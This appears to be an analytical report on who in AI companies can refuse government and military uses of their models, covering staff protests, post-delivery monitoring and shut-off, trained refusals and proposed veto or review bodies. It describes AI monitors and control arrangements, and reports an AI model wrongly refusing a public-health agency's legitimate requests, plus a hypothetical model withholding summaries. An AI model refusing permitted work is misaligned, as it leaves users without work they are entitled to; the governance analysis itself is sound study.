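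Turner answers that this seat produced no binding limit in the April contract. The terms The Information reported include no such limit, but Hassabis may have prevented something worse, as Turner acknowledges, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it. Turner also points out that Hassabis adopted this view only after Pichai rejected his request for a partly independent structure for DeepMind. Without it, the head of DeepMind could advise Pichai on a military contract but had no known power to stop one.

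Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai.

### Altman and the OpenAI agreement

More is known about who made OpenAI's deal. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead negotiator, called Altman while looking for alternatives to Anthropic, at least two days before the designation was announced. Michael recalled that Altman "was willing to jump", according to Hvylya's *Altman swoops in on Pentagon contracts hours after Anthropic defies Hegseth*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation.

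Altman told employees about the deal at a staff meeting on the afternoon of 27 February, hours before he announced it publicly. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he described the agreement as still emerging. He told them that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where, and that the government would not force a model to do a task it refused. Two national security officials at OpenAI, Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, also spoke. Staff heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for the leadership, so some group had discussed the terms. The public record does not show who belonged to that group or whether any member could have stopped Altman.

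Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned on 7 March. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports that she left on "principle". She accepted that AI has a role in national security but thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* reports that she called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining its guardrails.

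Kalinowski mostly objected to how quickly OpenAI had decided, and Altman partly agreed. By 3 March he had written to staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pressure on him. Many employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, researcher Aidan McLaughlin had publicly doubted that the deal was worth it, and customers were switching to Claude. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report to them.

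This pressure led Altman to go back to Michael and obtain stronger wording on surveillance. The employees' influence can't be separated from that of customers and outside critics, but OpenAI's staff may have achieved more in four days than Google's did in two months. They were also asking for less, since Altman could change a clause and keep the contract, whereas the letter to Pichai asked him to reject the work altogether.

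At a meeting on 3 March, Altman told employees that they might approve of the strikes on Iran and disapprove of the invasion of Venezuela, but said, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea (NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*).

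### Who is free to speak

Most of the named insiders who have described these disputes at length have left their companies. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced in June that he was leaving Google, saying its management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, publicly criticised the deal in April while still employed there and resigned in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified work, according to a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

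Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who had told Bloomberg that staff were being encouraged to trust the leadership, resigned on 20 October. Her earlier protest was about Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused to let her raise the contract at a team meeting. The contract forbids the companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies, so even an executive who agreed with Liguori would have had to break it to cut off the Israeli military.

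Liguori spoke despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In November a Google executive told staff in Britain that Google would not enforce such agreements against former employees who criticised the company. Until then, anyone bound by one took a legal risk by describing a failed attempt to stop a deal. Google told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process, offers staff safe ways to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation.

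People who leave in protest have usually lost the argument, so their accounts describe more failures than successes. Someone who persuaded Google to drop a project would have less reason to resign and could damage customer relations by talking about it. People who thought the deal was right also have little reason to write essays about it. Turner mentions one unnamed senior person who worked hard to stop the agreement, but that person has not told the story.

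Many insiders also see only a small part of the company. Turner spent months looking for someone able to refuse military work, but he apparently did not know that Google was withdrawing from the drone contest. The company withdrew on 11 February, two days after he first contacted Dean, yet his essay relies on Bloomberg's article for the episode. He concluded from the article that Google has an ethics review that can sometimes stop a project.

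### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

In 2018 Google's employees got the company to let its Project Maven contract lapse, but in 2026 it signed a much broader agreement over their objections. The 2018 victory was also incomplete. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Walker told staff that another company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service.

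Money is part of the explanation. Maven was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web, whereas the Pentagon's latest budget request included $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group alone. Yet Google also declined to bid for the $10 billion JEDI contract in 2018, while the Maven protest was still fresh. Google lacked some of the certifications JEDI required, which complicates the comparison, but the case still makes it doubtful that contract size is the only explanation.

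Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that employees have lost bargaining power because of layoffs and because companies hope AI will replace some engineers (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Her explanation fits the drop in signatures, from about 4,000 on the Maven petition to about 1,000 on the 2026 letter by early May. It applies less well to leading AI researchers, whom rivals were eager to hire. Turner's whole plan relied on Dean being hard to replace. These researchers still had leverage, but there is no public evidence that any of them threatened to use it together.

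Google had also made protest harder to organise. Laura Nolan said the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. In 2026 Turner found potential signatories by noting who had reacted to his posts with a heart, then wrote to them privately. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune in May that many colleagues still did not know about the deal. Google could satisfy the Maven protesters by letting the contract expire. They also had months to campaign against it while it was running, whereas the 2026 protesters had to stop a negotiation that the company had not announced to them.

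The removal of the weapons pledge in 2025 took away one of the staff's arguments, but it cannot be the main reason they failed, because employees won in 2018 before Google had any AI Principles. The removal is better understood as a sign that the leadership's aims had changed, a shift that began years earlier. In November 2019 Walker said publicly that Google wanted more Pentagon business, though he ruled out working directly on weapons programmes (Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019)). Two years later, *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) reported that the company was again pursuing a large military cloud contract.

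Refusal was less attractive to Google in 2026 because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. Google would have lost business without keeping AI out of classified work. The government had also just punished Anthropic. Turner thinks fear of the Trump administration partly explains why so many senior people did nothing, though he does not find the answer simple. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic and still reached a classified agreement with the Pentagon in May, so some public dissent was evidently safe, but refusing the terms themselves would have been riskier.

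The Maven protest may have worked against the staff in 2026. The New York Times reported in March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract, and that employees' signatures on the brief for Anthropic had added to their doubts. Google leaders who wanted defence work therefore had a reason to show the Pentagon that employees could not force the company to withdraw again.

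Google's growing interest in defence business is probably the most important of these causes, because it began years before Anthropic's punishment and the rival deals. In 2018 its leaders had less to lose by agreeing with the protesters. By 2026 they had spent years rebuilding the company's relationship with the Pentagon, and the employees had no formal power to stop them.

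## Deployment facts: what a company can see and stop after delivery

Even a company with full authority to refuse a government use of its model must be able to find out about the use and stop it. Both depend on where the model runs and who operates the computers. Google's leaders would have needed both abilities if they had come to share their employees' view a month after signing the classified agreement.

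### Three layers of protection

The fullest public account of these limits concerns Anthropic. Its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, described the company's systems in a sworn declaration, and the government offered no evidence to contradict it. In its August 2026 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. Live safeguards detect activity the company considers harmful and can sometimes intervene as it happens. Customers agree to a usage policy that rules out certain applications.

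The Pentagon has used a separate version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Its protections are weaker.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to decline some requests | Anthropic trains dedicated models for national security users |
| Live safeguards | Detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
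| Usage policy | Anthropic can suspend customers who break it | A contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

If an analyst asked Claude Gov to profile the organisers of a protest in Ohio, the monitor might give the prompt a high risk score. The score would not affect the answer, and nobody at Anthropic could read it. Judge Rita Lin did not identify who can read the scores. If Pentagon inspectors review them, the monitor may help them catch misuse, but it does not help Anthropic enforce its own rules.

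Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts either, so its ban on mass surveillance of Americans depended on the Pentagon keeping its promise. If an office broke that promise, Anthropic would have to hear about it from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper before it could complain.

Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude that is already in service, and the copy does not learn or degrade on its own. To change the model's behaviour, the company has to train a new one that replaces the old one completely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests, and the Pentagon decides when a new model goes into service.

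Anthropic presented this evidence to show that it could not sabotage a military operation, and Lin accepted it. The same evidence shows that the company could not have enforced its red lines on Claude Gov by technical means.

### Who runs the computers

A company has the most control over a model that it hosts itself. In its statement of 26 February, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had listed as Chinese military companies. In June 2026 it closed access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the Trump administration placed export controls on them (Masnick 2026). Anthropic was complying with the government in June rather than refusing it, but the shutdown shows that a company can withdraw a model quickly when it controls access.

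A cloud operator can also cut off a customer without seeing everything the customer does, as Microsoft did to an Israeli defence ministry unit in 2025.

When a model runs on a partner's platform, its maker has to work through other companies. In the arrangement Axios described in 2024, Anthropic supplied Claude, Amazon hosted it and Palantir provided the software officials used. To stop a use there, Anthropic would have to persuade Palantir or Amazon to act, or threaten to end its agreement with them. Either might refuse, since its own contract with the Pentagon could require it to keep the service running.

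An air-gapped network is cut off from the internet, so the AI company usually cannot reach a model running on one. The government and its contractors on the network keep the logs and can switch the model off. The company's staff can affect the model only if the government gives them access or installs something they have sent.

| Arrangement | Who can log prompts | Who can suspend the model | Who can update it |
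|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own cloud | The company | The company | The company |
| Partner's platform | The partner or the customer; the maker only if they share the logs | The partner or the customer | The maker supplies a new version, and the partner or customer installs it |
| Air-gapped network | The customer and its contractors on the network | The customer | The maker supplies a new version, and the customer decides whether to install it |

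These are typical arrangements, and a contract can give the maker more or less access. They also overlap. The government's secret and top secret clouds are cut off from the public internet, so a model can run in a cloud, on a partner's platform and behind an air gap at the same time. A promise to deploy "only in the cloud" therefore doesn't guarantee that the maker can see or stop anything.

Open-weight models leave the maker with even less control. Grogan argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) that a government holding a model's weights can use it on its own terms because no vendor can withdraw it. Grogan is right about withdrawal, but the model still has any refusals its maker trained into it, and the government has to retrain it to remove them.

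### OpenAI's cloud and its engineers

OpenAI says it has kept much more control than Anthropic had. It says its classified deployment runs only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone), and that running its own classifiers there will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon stays within OpenAI's red lines. It also criticises other AI companies for weakening their technical safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI doesn't name Anthropic there, but the criticism fits what Lin later found about Claude Gov.

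OpenAI's staff would need to see the classifiers' results to verify anything. Claude Gov's monitor also assesses prompts, but Anthropic cannot use the scores because they stay with the customer. OpenAI's published account does not explain who receives its classifiers' results or whether they can leave the classified network. OpenAI may also depend on a host, since Microsoft and Amazon have both arranged to offer its models for classified work. When Altman announced the deal, OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

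Amodei dismissed the arrangement in his internal memo of 27 February, calling the safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. Still, a classifier often can't identify the purpose of a request. An analyst building files on protesters could ask a model to tidy a spreadsheet, match two lists of names and write short biographies. Each request would look like ordinary office work unless the classifier examined them together.

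Engineers working beside the analysts might notice what the classifier missed. OpenAI says its cleared engineers will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract passages that Biddle obtained describe a more practical job, helping government employees install and use the system. They also allow the Pentagon to place the engineers in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that direct military operations.

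Cambridge researcher Sophia Goodfriend sees this as evidence of how closely the companies work with the military on surveillance and targeting. An engineer whose job is to make a system useful to a command has little incentive to obstruct it. The engineer also can't share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance, and they may include the people with authority to refuse. The released passages do not give her the power to stop a use herself, though the blacked-out section on system oversight might.

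OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards may not cover unclassified government use. Built In reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to lift all guardrails for government users in unclassified settings, while Anthropic did not. OpenAI could have done this and kept its filters if "guardrails" means only usage restrictions. If the term also includes filters, OpenAI's assurances about its classified service do not apply to its unclassified one.

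### When Claude refused the CDC

In the best-documented case of a model refusing a US agency, commercial Claude declined prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The refusal was unintended. Lin did not describe the prompts, but a public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens, which commercial models treat cautiously.

Anthropic worked with its partners and the government on a fix, and told the Pentagon by email that the issue was "almost resolved". Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the fix.

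The government nevertheless cited the incident repeatedly in its briefs against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit also gave weight to such refusals. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested.

An accidental refusal can disrupt a customer as much as a deliberate one, but the difference matters a great deal to the question of authority. Once people at Anthropic considered the matter, they sided with the agency. The case shows that a company can correct its model's refusals when the customer reports them and the partners cooperate, but it is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic used the same process to impose a refusal.

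### A question about Venezuela

Anthropic had even less information about military operations. One of its executives reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The reported question seems to conflict with Amodei's statement of 26 February that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

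Whether the two conflict depends on what the executive asked, which the public does not know. Emil Michael said the executive questioned the "propriety" of the use. Lin noted that the record did not show whether the concern was about Claude's ability to do the work, about law or morality, or about something else. According to Stanciuc's summary, the D.C. Circuit's opinion refers to a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

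Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. If the executive only asked Palantir about the contract, that would be compatible with Amodei's statement, since a supplier can ask whether a customer is following the terms without opposing the operation. A company that can't read the prompts would also naturally ask. If the executive told Palantir that Claude should not have been involved, the statement looks less accurate, although Amodei could answer that one executive's remark was not the company's position.

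Michael's memo described the use as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with Palantir, the Pentagon's main contractor. If Anthropic had disagreed, it would have had to dispute that with Palantir after Claude had done the work.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

The Iran campaign was a clearer test of what Anthropic could see. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February that the US military had used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products. According to press reports cited in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), Claude was the main AI tool of Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East. The reports said it ran inside Palantir's Maven system and helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed on 12 March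 that Palantir was still using Claude.

The ban gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out, so this use may not have violated it. Abiri writes that the military had built Claude too deeply into its classified systems to remove it at once. The government had just called Anthropic a security threat but still relied on its model, which Anthropic had no technical means to withdraw.

Abiri concludes that neither Anthropic's principles for Claude nor its contract could settle whether AI should identify bombing targets, and that legislatures should decide. His case for public rules is reasonable, but the Iran reports don't show that the contract failed. If officers approved the targets that Claude proposed, the campaign crossed neither of Anthropic's red lines, and the company had no known right to refuse it.

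According to Biddle, an American air strike on the first day of the war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in that strike, he said he did not know. Amodei had obvious reasons to be vague, but his answer is consistent with Ramasamy's undisputed evidence that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.

Anthropic opposed autonomous weapons partly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough. Records of Claude's mistakes in combat would be the best evidence of its reliability, but the Pentagon holds any such records, so Anthropic has to rely on whatever feedback the Pentagon chooses to give.

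### Refusal built into the model

A company that expects to be unable to monitor its model after delivery can still try to prevent some uses by training the model to decline certain requests. The model will then decline them even on an isolated network, without anyone at the company stepping in. The people who choose the training therefore make these refusal decisions before delivery.

Suppose a security service asks a model on an air-gapped network for a list of journalists to arrest. If the training works, the model declines, and no sales executive can reverse the refusal when it happens. But the service can rephrase the request or try another company's model, and nobody at the first company will know about the refusal. The model may also decline a legitimate request from an officer investigating threats against the same journalists, because it cannot check who is asking or why.

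Anthropic decides what ordinary versions of Claude refuse to do, and has published many of its reasons. In January 2026 it issued a 79-page "constitution" describing the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Anthropic told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution", and the constitution itself allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it. Abiri infers that it does not govern the military's version of Claude. That goes somewhat further than Anthropic's wording, under which some of the same refusals may remain. He is right that the public has no equivalent document for Claude Gov, so outsiders cannot tell which refusals Anthropic kept or who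 chose them.

Anthropic trains Claude Gov, but the Pentagon tests each version before approving it and can ask for changes. If the testers found that a new model declined to analyse intercepted messages, they could keep the old one and complain to Anthropic. A trained refusal therefore reaches the network only if the Pentagon accepts it or fails to notice it. Two documents that Biddle obtained indicate that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI to minimise refusals, though both the Pentagon and OpenAI call them drafts and say the final contract had no such provision.

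The government argued in court that Anthropic could secretly build its "moral and policy judgments" into a new version, an argument based on the possibility that testers might miss something. Bloomberg Government reported that two of the appeals judges thought the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's distrust of the supplier were together sufficient grounds for Hegseth's decision.

Their eventual ruling could make trained refusals legally risky even when the company is open about them. CCIA notes that the majority read the word "deny" in the 2018 law as "to decline to grant or allow". That definition closely fits a model trained to decline a lawful military request. On its face, it also fits a filter like OpenAI's, though the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's filter by contract.

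### Refusing after delivery

A company can say no at five points, but two have largely passed once the government has the model: when it decides whether to bid and when it negotiates terms. It can reconsider those decisions only when the customer wants a new contract or an amendment. The other three points depend on who runs the model.

| Point of refusal | The company runs the service | A partner or the government runs the model |
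|---|---|---|
| Configuring the model | Open at any time, through filters and updates | Open only for the next version, which the customer can reject |
| Suspending a live service | Technically open, though the contract may forbid it | Closed unless the partner or the customer cooperates |
| Not renewing | Open, and the company can then end access | Open, but the customer has to remove the model |

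A company in the right-hand column has the most influence when the customer wants something new. An installed copy of Claude does not improve, and Hegseth wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their release. If a supplier withheld its next version, the Pentagon would still have a working model, but one that fell further behind competing models every month. That would put pressure on future purchases, but it would not stop the use the company objected to.

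## Theory and proposals: what would make refusal authority effective, and who should hold it

Once a government runs a model on its own network, the company that supplied it can do little about how officials use it. An effective refusal therefore usually has to come before the company signs the contract, from someone the sales team cannot ignore. Writers disagree about whether that person needs a veto and whether a private company should have such power over an elected government.

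### The argument for a veto

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions that develop AI give someone a formal veto over military and abusive uses. It calls the veto a "governance primitive", meaning a basic component from which an institution can build its other rules. The paper is mainly about universities, research funders and the online repositories where researchers publish models, but its argument would also apply to a company that sells to governments.

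They condense the argument into a formula with five symbols:

- K is ethical knowledge, such as reviews and impact assessments.
- A is institutional authority to refuse or block a use.
- R means that someone has identified a credible risk.
- V is a veto protected by law and procedure.
- M is militarisation or abusive deployment.

The formula starts from two premises. The first is that militarisation follows if an institution has the knowledge but no authority to refuse [(K ∧ ¬A) ⇒ M]. The second is that militarisation does not happen if the institution has the knowledge, a protected veto and an identified risk [(K ∧ V ∧ R) ⇒ ¬M]. The paper concludes from these that militarisation is much less likely where a veto exists [P(M | V) ≪ P(M | ¬V)].

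The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Suppose that institutions with a veto have the knowledge and identify the risk in only 30 per cent of cases. The premises rule out militarisation only in those cases, so the rate could be as high as 70 per cent. Suppose also that half of the institutions without a veto have knowledge and no authority. The premises make militarisation certain only in that half, so their rate could be as low as 50 per cent. Militarisation could therefore be more common with a veto even if both premises are true. Sahoo and colleagues would need evidence of how often reviewers notice a risk to rule this out, and they offer none.

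The premises are also too strong. In 2018 Google's employees knew what Project Maven was for and had no authority to end it, but the company let the contract lapse. Sahoo and colleagues could answer that Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had the authority. If so, their first premise hardly ever applies to a company, because somebody there can always decline to sign. The second premise assumes that whoever holds the veto will use it and that the customer can't go elsewhere, but Palantir took over the work after Google left Maven.

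A small mathematical model in an appendix divides responsibility among n people who have to coordinate, each doing so with probability α, so the share anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/n. With the default values of six people and α = 0.95, that share is about 13 per cent. Another equation, for competitors who gain when others hold back, gives a restraint of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the default values. Harm starts at 100 and falls in proportion to the product of documentation, enforceability and restraint, so even perfect documentation reduces it only to about 98.

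To add a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set enforceability to 1 and restraint to the level the veto is supposed to enforce. If that level is 0.9, harm drops to 10. If it is 0, because nobody uses the veto, harm is 100, slightly worse than with no veto. The veto's apparent benefit therefore comes from the restraint they assumed.

The arguments the paper makes in words are more convincing. When many people share responsibility for a decision, each can blame the others. Institutions that turn down military money lose ground to those that accept it. Staff can also come to treat a thorough ethics review as a substitute for changing the decision, which Sahoo and colleagues call "ethics laundering". These are good reasons to expect that knowledge without authority will often fail, though they don't show that it always will.

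The paper also cites three precedents, and medical research is the closest. In the United States, an institutional review board has to approve a federally funded study on human subjects before it begins. The researchers have to obey the board, and an institution without a working board can lose its federal research money. But the government enforces that board's veto, whereas a similar board at an AI company might have to refuse the government itself. The other two precedents, nuclear inspections and export controls, also depend on state power, and under export controls the government is the one that can veto a company's sales.

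Sahoo and colleagues recognise that people could abuse a veto, so they would limit it to dangers defined in advance, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and let a committee decide by vote. The committee would include people from communities the technology could harm, and its members would be protected from retaliation. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. One weakness is that a defence agency's grant goes ahead if the committee fails to decide within 30 days, so a member who wants the money would only need to delay the vote.

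### Turner's alternative: a review body that cannot block

Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, designed a review body that could not block a contract. He wanted a plan that a company's leaders might accept even if its cloud division disliked it. In the general version he published, the body would check government contracts against two standards. The first requires a person to exercise real control over each use of force. The second bars the customer from using AI for bulk profiling of people who are not already individually under investigation.

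The body would have seven members:

- At least four would come from teams that mainly do AI research or development.
- Two would come from teams that work on defence or public-sector deployments.
- One would come from outside AI research and engineering, such as a lawyer who knows the law of armed conflict.

The company's chief scientist would appoint the members after consulting its executives. Members from the defence or public-sector teams would have to step aside if their team or managers had originated, negotiated or run the contract. Each review would need at least four members to take part.

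For a contract that might involve targeting or profiling, the body would have ten business days to finish its review after confirming that it had all the documents. It could extend the deadline once, by up to ten business days. Only the chief scientist or the chief executive could override an adverse finding, and they would have to explain why in writing. Each year the company's AI staff would receive a report that included the number of overrides. Microsoft publishes how many cases its Sensitive Uses reviewers handle, but Turner wanted staff to know how often leaders had overruled the reviewers.

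To change or abolish the body, the company would have to give its AI staff 30 days' written notice and disclose any unresolved findings. Turner had seen Google's 2018 principles quietly lose their force, and he wanted to make that harder to repeat.

The body's one real blocking power would be that nobody could remove the monitoring and shut-off tools from a covered deployment without its approval. The design would also keep general-purpose models off air-gapped networks, where the company could not monitor them. Customers on those networks could use only narrow models for tasks such as translation, under licences that expire after a year. The Pentagon would probably object to this restriction most, since it already uses general-purpose models on such networks.

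### An invented targeting contract

Suppose an army offers an AI company $80 million for a system that recommends targets from drone video. It will produce 900 recommendations a day for three officers to approve. If each officer works an eight-hour shift, that leaves about a minute and a half per target. Turner's rules would apply roughly as follows:

1. The sales team prepares a bid. A research member of the review body sees that the system helps to select targets and orders a full review before the company signs.
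2. The body's staff collect the contract, the system design and the army's legal analysis. The body confirms that the file is complete, which starts the ten days.
3. One member belongs to the team that negotiated the bid and steps aside, leaving six.
4. On the ninth day the members still disagree about the officers' workload, so they extend the review.
5. On the sixteenth day, five of the six find that the contract breaks the rule on human control, because an officer can't form an independent judgement of each target so quickly.
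6. The chief scientist hears of the finding within two business days. She then has two more to approve the contract herself or pass the finding to the chief executive, and she passes it on.
7. The chief executive writes that officers can reject any recommendation and that the army has promised to add staff. He signs.
8. The same five members maintain their finding. Five votes are enough to send a finding about weapons to a committee of the board, which may ask for a briefing but does not have to act.
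9. In the annual report, AI staff read that the chief executive overrode one finding and that the body still disagreed.

The process could fail at the first step. Intelligence analysis that supports a human targeting decision falls outside the weapons standard. If the sales team described the system that way and the research member agreed, the body might not examine it until after the signing. The body might also never receive the army's legal analysis. Its members could then wait and be blamed for the delay, or declare the file complete without a document they needed. If they missed the deadline, the contract could go ahead.

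The chief scientist has a lot of influence over the outcome because she chooses the members and can remove one during a term, provided she explains the removal to the others in writing. A chief scientist who wanted few adverse findings could appoint people unlikely to make them.

The annual count may also be too vague to worry anyone. Staff would not see the finding or the chief executive's reasons, and an override in January might not be reported until the end of the year. An engineer assigned to the targeting system could learn more by asking for its status. If leaders had overridden a finding on it, the company could not require her to keep working on it as a condition of employment. This right to decline may be the strongest part of the design, because a project that many engineers refuse to work on will slow down regardless of what the chief executive has signed.

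Turner's plan still depends on staff caring about the number and having the leverage to act on it. Google's employees had less leverage in 2026 than in 2018. No large cloud company has adopted such a system, so nobody knows how staff would respond.

### Speed, independence and quiet removal

| | Blocking veto | Advice with disclosure | Chief executive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slower, especially if someone appeals | Up to 20 business days, plus time to answer a finding | Hours if necessary |
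| Independence | Strong if members cannot lose their jobs over a decision | Moderate, since the chief scientist appoints the members | None from the chief executive |
| Resistance to quiet removal | Depends on who can change the committee's rules | Staff get 30 days' notice | None, since a successor can change policy without telling anyone |

A chief executive can act quickly, which can help the company refuse a deal as well as make one. Dario Amodei rejected the Pentagon's terms two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and a committee with a 20-day review would have missed the deadline. But Sam Altman also acted quickly, and he later called the resulting contract rushed.

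The veto is the strongest of the three when a decision is made, but it also gives others more reason to remove its holder. Google's Lemonaid committee had that kind of power in 2020, and outsiders can't tell who has it now.

Turner's requirement of written reasons works like a temporary veto, because the contract has to wait for them. But his draft weakens this by giving leaders 30 days to write them, which a company might read as permission to sign first. A clearer rule would forbid signing until the chief executive had given the reasons to the reviewers and the board. This would add little delay and let directors object while they could still stop the contract.

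### The case for leaving the decision to governments

Making refusal authority effective is only desirable if companies should have it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state should keep control of every military decision that AI supports. They divide this "decision sovereignty" into six kinds of control:

- what kinds of AI output may inform which actions;
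- which model or reviewer handles each task;
- when to install, replace or restore a version;
- when the system refuses a request or refers it to a superior;
- what the system records for later inspection;
- who gives final approval.

A supplier can weaken this control without intending any harm. It can train refusals into the model, change the model's behaviour in an update, or threaten to withdraw it. It may know things about the model that the customer cannot check. Officers may gradually adapt their habits to whatever the model does well. Suppose a headquarters uses a model to summarise intercepted messages, and a new version declines to summarise those that mention hospitals. The officers remain formally in charge but have lost information they may need to avoid bombing a hospital.

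The danger is real, though in Anthropic's case the Pentagon's control over the installed copy of Claude had already reduced it. Trained refusals and the difficulty of replacing the model were more serious problems.

Wei and Shu's remedy is less hostile to suppliers than Hegseth's objection to suppliers' "veto power" might suggest. They want the state to own the software that assigns tasks, keeps records and requires human approval, and to treat commercial models as replaceable parts of it. The military would have to show that it could continue a mission if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. If it could, a supplier could decline some work without putting the mission at risk, and the government would have less need to demand "any lawful use" from every supplier.

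The Pentagon's slow move off Claude showed that replacing a model is harder than the design suggests. A replacement is also little use if every leading supplier has trained its model to decline the same task. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and withhold their system's internal methods, so nobody else can test how well it would work.

The government's case also rests on the democratic argument that voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) accept that this makes "all lawful use" seem reasonable at first. Governments have legal duties to their citizens and exist to serve the public, while companies must consider their shareholders. They still reject the standard because it assumes that the law is adequate and that the government will obey it.

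### The case for letting suppliers refuse

The simplest argument for giving suppliers the authority to refuse is that a company may choose what it sells. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was prepared to do to change their products. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) called the threats against the company "a chilling abuse of government power".

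This argument is strongest when the government has other suppliers, as the Pentagon did. If every leading company refused, an army could be left without a technology that its enemies had. The government might then try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act. The Institute for Law & AI describes the broader powers in that law as largely untested, and the government has barely used its power to allocate goods since the Korean War. A court might therefore have to decide how far a company's freedom to choose its customers goes.

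Suppliers also know their products well. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that companies have more detailed information about their models than governments do and often notice risks sooner. It is especially concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement. The officers in the targeting example might approve nearly everything the system recommended, and a company that had tested the system could warn them how often it was wrong.

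But a supplier's knowledge is limited because the supplier may not see how the customer uses the model. Technical knowledge is also a poor reason to refuse surveillance work that a model does accurately. The Internet Governance Project itself thinks the Pentagon is right to worry that a restriction built into Claude could prevent necessary work.

The human rights argument applies even if the model has no faults. Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards for all companies, a company should respect human rights even where national law does not protect them. Companies facing conflicting requirements should "seek ways to honor the principles of internationally recognized human rights", as quoted by Allison-Hope and Levine. If local conditions prevent a company from doing this fully, it should do as much as it can and be able to show its efforts.

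Allison-Hope and Levine give three reasons why lawful use is too low a standard:

- A country's law may permit what human rights law forbids. They cite the lack of a federal privacy law in the United States.
- A government may signal that it does not intend to follow the law, or dismantle the teams that help it to comply.
- A company that accepts the standard in one country will find it harder to resist governments elsewhere.

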